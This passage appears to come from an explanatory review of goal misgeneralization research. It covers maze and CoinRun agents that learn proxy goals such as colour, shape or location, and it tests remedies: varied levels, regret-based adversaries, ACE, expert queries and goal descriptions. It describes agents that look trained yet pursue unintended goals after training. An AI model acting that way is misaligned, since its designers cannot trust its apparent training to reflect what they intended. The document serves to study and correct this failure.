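Networks often go through several stages of training with different goals. Brown and Young studied how these stages combine by training 298 agents in small mazes. In each stage, the goal was an object with a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some agents trained in one stage and others in two with different goals. In some stages, the mazes also contained a worthless second object.

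The researchers then placed each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They used 24 objects, some in colours or shapes that no agent had been trained to reach, and tested every pair, which made 276 test environments. Each agent played 100 episodes in each environment.

Training didn't require agents to choose consistently among unfamiliar objects, but most did. Brown and Young used three-quarters of the object pairs to give each object a score for each agent, much like a chess rating. The scores correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of the other pairs, excluding near-ties. Preferences this consistent make it reasonable to describe the agents as having goals, at least in the behavioural sense.

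Shape usually influenced these preferences more than colour. For example, an agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects. But an agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. The cross had the strongest influence of any feature, and black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the weakest.

Agents often kept goals from the first stage of training after the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. If the two goals shared a feature, the second stage made the agent value that feature more and the new feature less than it otherwise would have. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

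Brown and Young explain these effects with a model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. In the simplest case, where all features are equally salient (equally quick to gain value), their formula is

**w**′ = **w** + [(*V* − **w** · **g**) / (**g** · **g**)] **g**

Here **w** lists the value of each feature before a stage of training, and **w**′ lists the values afterwards. The vector **g** has a 1 for each feature of the goal and a 0 for every other feature, and *V* is the value the goal reaches by the end of training. Training raises the value of each of the goal's features by an equal share of the gap between the goal's current value and *V*. Geometrically, this is a projection, the smallest change to the feature values that brings the goal up to *V*.

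Suppose all values start at 0 and the target is 4. Training on a red cross raises red and cross to 2 each. A red plus is then already worth 2 because it is red, so training on it adds only 2 more, 1 for red and 1 for plus.

| Training | Red | Cross | Plus | Value of red cross | Value of red plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Red cross, then red plus | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
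| Red plus only | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

After both stages, the agent values the red cross at 5 and the red plus at 4, although the red plus was its most recent goal. The second stage never lowered the value of the cross because the mazes in that stage contained no crosses. The plus ended with half the value it would have had without the first stage.

The full formula adds a matrix of saliences, which Brown and Young fitted to the agents' choices. With the fitted saliences, if all values start at 0, about two-thirds of a red cross's value comes from its shape, but slightly more than half of a red diamond's value comes from its colour. This matches what the two agents did.

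The fitted model predicted the preferred object in 87.71% of clear cases. A version that used only the last stage was correct in 77.28%, so earlier training matters. A version that used both stages but ignored their order reached 87.10%, so order has only a small effect overall. Brown and Young trained one agent per sequence, using one type of network and one algorithm. The random seed mattered a lot in the colour experiments, so patterns across many agents are more reliable than the preferences of any one agent.

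### Why colour won in one maze and shape in another

The 2022 agents appeared to follow colour, while Brown and Young's mostly followed shape. Visibility probably explains part of the difference. Brown and Young drew every object on a 16-by-16 block of pixels, so none of their shapes could vanish as the red line did. Their red, green and blue objects also used one colour channel each, whereas yellow uses two and so overlaps with both red and green. The 2022 test compared one gem with one line, while Brown and Young averaged over many objects. Their results varied from shape to shape, so a different pair in 2022 might have produced a different result. The networks also differed, and no experiment has changed these factors one at a time.

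Research on image classifiers also gives little support for a general rule. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, measured how much networks rely on a feature by suppressing it. Models relied most on shape for everyday photographs, emphasized colour for medical images, and relied more on texture for satellite and aerial images. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) distinguishes how well a feature predicts the right answer from its availability, or how easily a network picks it up. In its experiments, networks could rely on a highly available feature even when another feature was a better predictor. In the yellow line experiment, colour and shape predicted the reward equally well, so a difference in availability could easily have decided the outcome.

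An agent's choice between two objects also may not show everything it has learned. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) notes that such tests show which feature dominates when two conflict, but that the network may still represent the other feature. An agent that goes to the yellow gem may also have learned the line's shape, just as the maze network tracked cheese that it did not pursue.

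### Selection among policies a model already has

If a network already contains several policies, training may mainly change how often it uses each one. Barzdukas and colleagues isolated this effect in a language model with 1 billion parameters. After training on 1,500 example answers, the model answered as "Alice" about half the time and as "Bob" the other half.

Reinforcement learning on label A, which Alice answers and Bob refuses, then made the model answer as Alice almost every time. Training on label B similarly made it answer as Bob. The final accuracy on label A was 63%, close to the original model's 65.1% before it learned either role, so the model kept most of its ability.

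Alice won because Bob earned nothing on label A. In CoinRun, going right and seeking the coin earn the same reward in training, and Barzdukas and colleagues prove a result for such ties. Let *wᵢ* be the share of the time that a model uses policy *i*, *rᵢ* the average reward of that policy, and *R* the average reward of the whole mixture. Each share depends on an adjustable score, and training changes that score at the rate

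*wᵢ*(*rᵢ* − *R*).

Suppose an untrained CoinRun agent goes right 40% of the time, seeks the coin 20% of the time and stands still 40% of the time. Going right and seeking the coin each earn a reward of 10, and standing still earns 0, so the average reward is 6. The score for going right grows at a rate of 0.4 × (10 − 6) = 1.6, and the score for seeking the coin grows at 0.2 × (10 − 6) = 0.8. When two policies earn the same reward, training amplifies whichever starts out more likely, so a small initial bias towards the proxy can grow.

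The proof assumes that the policies stay fixed and only their shares change, but training an ordinary network can change both. The experiment with Alice and Bob does not test the result about ties, because the two policies earned different rewards. It also does not show that ordinary networks contain separate policies, because the researchers built these two in.

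## Tests of the proposed remedies

Training amplifies a small initial bias towards a proxy only while pursuing the proxy yields as much reward as pursuing the intended goal. The most direct remedy is to add training levels where pursuing the proxy yields less.

Langosco and colleagues tested this remedy in CoinRun by training agents with the coin placed at random in different shares of their levels. Agents trained with random placement in just 2% of levels missed the coin far less often in the test, and larger shares helped more.

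The maze was harder to fix. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the cheese confined to a region in the top right corner, and varied the size of that region. The larger the region, the better the agents did when the cheese could be anywhere, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. One likely reason is that a mouse loses little by heading for the corner first if the cheese is only a few squares away from it.

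The kind of variety in training matters more than the amount. Agents trained on almost 100 million levels with the coin always at the end still ran past it when it was moved, whereas agents trained on 100,000 levels did so less often when the coin was placed randomly in just 2,000 of them. Similarly, training on longer episodes corrected the preference for shields in Monster Gridworld. Timing may also matter. Brown and Young found that goals learned early persist, which suggests that adding levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal late in training could leave the proxy partly in place.

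The main difficulty in diversifying training data is knowing what to vary. Moving the coin is an obvious change after watching an agent run past it, but an agent trained with moving coins might have learned to seek anything yellow, and only levels with other yellow objects would reveal this. Shah and colleagues recommend diverse training data but acknowledge that designers may not foresee every relevant kind of diversity.

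### How rare is too rare

Langosco and colleagues did not test any share between zero and 2% for the training levels that distinguish the intended goal from the proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied how rare such levels can be before training fails, first in theory and then in experiments.

A level is *C*-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls short of the best possible intended reward by more than *C*. The definition requires only one such policy because a mouse may have two equally short routes to the corner, only one of which passes the cheese.

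Let α be the share of *C*-distinguishing levels in training and β their share afterwards, with all other levels non-distinguishing. Rewards are scaled so that the total for a level lies between 0 and 1. Real training stops before it reaches perfection, so a policy π counts as trained if its average intended reward *V* is within some shortfall ε of the best possible:

*V*(π; training) ≥ max *V*(training) − ε.

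According to the theorem about ordinary training, if α ≤ ε, at least one policy meets this condition but still pursues the proxy goal optimally after training. Its intended reward is then more than β*C* below the best possible.

For example, a mouse that always runs to the corner loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most α. If α = 0.01 and ε = 0.02, the mouse counts as trained because its average loss is at most 0.01, which is below ε. But if 90% of the levels after training are distinguishing and *C* is 0.5, the same mouse can lose more than 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 on average.

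The size of each loss matters too. If the mouse lost only 0.1 by running to the corner first in each distinguishing level, it would still count as trained with α = 0.1, because 0.1 × 0.1 is again 0.01. This could explain why agents kept using location when the cheese was always near the corner.

The theorem shows what is possible but doesn't predict what a network will learn. A policy that seeks the cheese also counts as trained, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately leave out the inductive bias that would favour one trained policy over another. Friedl and colleagues' lemma about goals that training cannot separate has the same limit.

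Assuming that every goal consistent with training is equally likely would be the wrong way to fill this gap. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) criticizes that assumption with the example of an agent that finds an unattended albino snake. Under the assumption, an agent that had learned not to steal goats or garden snakes would still be as likely to steal this snake as to walk away. In practice, agents can learn what theft is and apply the concept to new cases, though imperfectly.

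### Letting an adversary choose the levels

Adding more distinguishing levels would help, but designers may not know which levels those are. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose a training method that can find them without anyone identifying the proxy. It uses regret, which is how much less reward a policy earns in a level than the best possible policy would. A second program, the adversary, selects the levels where the policy's regret is highest, and the policy trains on them.

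Suppose a mouse has learned to run to the corner where the cheese usually is. When the cheese is there, the mouse's regret is zero, so the adversary has no reason to select that level. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse may earn nothing where a better policy would earn almost 1, so the adversary selects many such levels. Training on them with the ordinary reward discourages running to the corner. As the mouse learns to go to the cheese, its regret in these levels falls, and the adversary moves on to the levels where its regret is now highest.

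This objective is called minimax expected regret. If Λ is a mix of levels and *G* is the policy's expected regret, training looks for the policy that achieves

min over π of max over Λ of *G*(π; Λ).

An adversary that looked for low rewards could keep choosing mazes where walls block off the cheese. No policy can earn a reward there, so the agent being trained would learn nothing. Selecting mazes for high regret avoids this problem because regret is zero when no policy could do better. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that training against the lowest reward can still produce goal misgeneralization when some levels offer little reward to any policy.

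They prove that any policy within ε of the minimax-regret optimum is also within ε of the best intended reward after training, whatever the values of α and β. The policy in their model observes the whole level, so a perfect policy would have zero regret everywhere. A policy within ε of the optimum therefore has a regret of at most ε in its worst level, and so on any mix of levels. The mouse that runs to the corner passed ordinary training with an average loss of 0.01, but it would fail here because the adversary could choose exclusively levels in which it loses more than 0.5.

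This guarantee depends on idealized assumptions:

- The adversary can find the worst levels among all possible ones.
- Those levels include the situations the policy will meet after training.
- The reward is correct even in rare levels.
- Training comes within ε of the optimum.

Some of these assumptions can be relaxed. If the adversary is imperfect, the bound weakens in proportion to how far it falls short. If the policy sees only part of the level, the bound must also allow for regret that no single policy could avoid. But nothing ensures that real training gets close to the optimum. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) gives a similarly conditional guarantee, that a policy can solve every solvable level if it and the adversary reach an equilibrium.

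### Results in three gridworlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in three small maze environments. Ordinary training drew new levels from a fixed mix. Distinguishing levels made up between 0.001% and 10% of that mix, with 0% and 100% included for comparison. They then tested the policies only on distinguishing levels.

| Environment | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share that ordinary training needed |
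|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

These thresholds differ tenfold between environments, so the 2% that worked in CoinRun is not a general rule. Running ordinary training for much longer improved robustness only slightly in Cheese on a Dish.

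The researchers tested two regret-based methods, which both store levels with high estimated regret and train on them repeatedly. Robust prioritized level replay can store only levels from the original generator, while ACCEL also makes small random edits to stored levels. In Cheese in the Corner, both methods worked when 1% of the generated levels were distinguishing, and some versions worked with fewer. In most cases, the adversary raised the share of distinguishing levels well above their share in the original mix.

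The best version of ACCEL worked in all three environments at every share above zero, even one level in 100,000. However, it used an algorithm that calculated the highest possible reward in each maze exactly, which is feasible only in simple environments. More practical versions had to estimate this maximum from the highest reward the agent had earned in each level.

With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training in Keys and Chests. Most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, while the distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. With so few chests, the agent was unlikely to earn a high reward by chance, so the estimate of the achievable reward could be far too low. The agent's regret then appeared small in the levels that would have exposed its excessive key collecting.

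*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes regret estimation as a fundamental challenge for this type of training. Poor estimates can lead the adversary to select levels where the agent did badly by chance. Better estimates would make the method more useful, but not if the adversary had no distinguishing levels to choose from.

When the share of distinguishing levels was zero, level replay had nothing suitable to store, and the edits in the main ACCEL experiments never turned a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed edits that could do so, ACCEL could prevent the failure even when the share started at zero. Designers using this method don't need to know which feature the agent will rely on, but they must still let the adversary change it.

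### Separating goals without new rewards

Sometimes designers cannot train with a correct reward on any level where the intended goal and the proxy lead to different behavior. The original reward then cannot separate the two goals, so designers need information from another source.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested a method called ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation) in *CoinRun*. They started with an agent trained on levels with the coin at the right-hand end. The agent then explored 50 new levels that had randomly placed coins and gave no rewards, and ACE compared images from these levels with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training. ACE produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person could choose between them by looking at one typical image for each, and the agent then trained on the new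 levels for 100,000 more steps using the chosen function.

The researchers tested four agents on 50,000 levels:

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Simple policy that always moves right | 55.50% |
| Standard trained agent | 59.13% |
| ACE without human choice | 65.42% |
| ACE with human choice | 71.70% |

The version without human choice pursued the average of the two candidate rewards. This works reasonably well in CoinRun because an agent can often pursue both goals in the same level, but it would work less well where one goal rules out the other.

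The scores are encouraging, and in one level the ACE agent went back for a coin that the standard agent ignored. But the ACE agents also had extra practice in the new levels, which could account for some of their advantage. ACE is proprietary, and the paper's lead author is affiliated with Aligned AI Limited, so the results come from the method's developer. Armstrong and colleagues tested it in only one game, where two candidate goals were enough. They also cite an earlier method, DivDis, which uses unlabelled data to separate explanations that fit the training data equally well. It trains one network with several outputs and penalizes the outputs for agreeing too closely on the unlabelled data.

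### Asking an expert

Trinh and colleagues let a CoinRun agent ask an expert for help during the test. The expert was a second agent, trained with randomly placed coins, that chose the next move whenever the first agent asked. In five versions of the method, the first agent asked when a measure of its confidence in its next move fell below a threshold based on its training levels.

All five versions did better than an agent without help, even when they rarely asked for it. But they asked mostly at the right-hand wall, after passing the coin, and seldom when they came across the coin. An agent that has learned to go right is unlikely to become uncertain when the coin is moved.

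The researchers then used a program that detects unusual inputs, applied to either the game screen or the agent's internal activity. These versions did better than the confidence-based ones, especially the one that used internal activity. But asking the expert for help at random moments worked about as well as the detectors and significantly better than the confidence measures. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests worked because they came earlier in the level, when the expert could still guide the agent to the coin.

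Asking for help at better times could improve performance a great deal. Policies that learned when to ask the expert by training on the test levels did much better than every other method and outperformed the expert playing alone. In practice, though, designers would not have those levels in advance.

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods in 19 environments and found that none was consistently best. Even the most successful methods came first in only three environments, and asking at random again beat more sophisticated methods in several. In 10 environments, policies trained with access to the expert and the test conditions did substantially better. The paper's CoinRun test made the levels harder instead of moving the coin, so it is better evidence about asking for help with difficult levels than about correcting a wrong goal.

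Training may help agents ask better questions. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) trained language-model agents by rewarding them for detecting ambiguity and asking a person useful questions. It used 120 training tasks and 30 new test tasks in each of two areas, database queries and software engineering. The agents asked fewer unnecessary questions and missed fewer necessary ones, and training in one area also helped in the other. This is more promising than the CoinRun results, but these tasks reward an agent for noticing missing information, and a misgeneralizing agent may not notice that anything is missing.

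### Stating the goal in words

Designers could also describe the task to the agent in ordinary language. Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite work by Starace (2023) that does this to make the intended goal easier to learn than a proxy. Unlike the reward in CoinRun, a description can distinguish "get the coin" from "go to the right-hand end".

Telling the agent its goal in words only works if the agent understands the instruction correctly. If it receives the instruction "get the coin" only in levels where the coin is on the right, it could learn that these words mean "go right". The instruction adds information if the agent, or a language model it relies on, has learned elsewhere what a coin is.

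Specifying goals explicitly may not determine which goal an agent pursues, either. In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn et al. studied a simple environment in which they could specify some goals to the agents but not others. The agents generally pursued a mixture of goals, and their choices were often hard to explain. Dorn et al. suggest that subtle features of the environment determined which goal an agent pursued.

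*Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) uses a language model to identify situations in which the agent is likely to fail, then trains a new reward model on the language model's preferences about the agent's behaviour. The extra information is the language model's judgement of what the designers want, so any mistakes in that judgement can carry over to the agent.

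### Keeping several candidate goals

Shah and colleagues discuss a more general approach, in which a system keeps several candidate goals that fit its training and defers to people when those goals conflict. In CoinRun, it could keep both "go right" and "get the coin", and ask a person only when the two goals require different moves. ACE is a simple version, with two candidate goals and one question.

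A system with many candidate goals could find some disagreement among them in almost every new situation and constantly ask people for guidance. With too few, it might leave out the intended goal and proceed without asking when all the remaining candidates are wrong. People must also be able to judge the cases the system shows them, which is easy with a picture of a coin but harder when the candidates differ only in consequences that people cannot readily see.

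The amount of work required of people also depends on when they provide the missing information. Varied training requires designers to anticipate the important differences, and regret-based training still requires a correct reward for whatever levels the adversary finds. ACE needs examples of the new situation and a single human choice, after which the agent can act alone. An agent that asks an expert needs no such examples in advance, but the expert must remain available while it acts, and the agent must ask before it does any harm.
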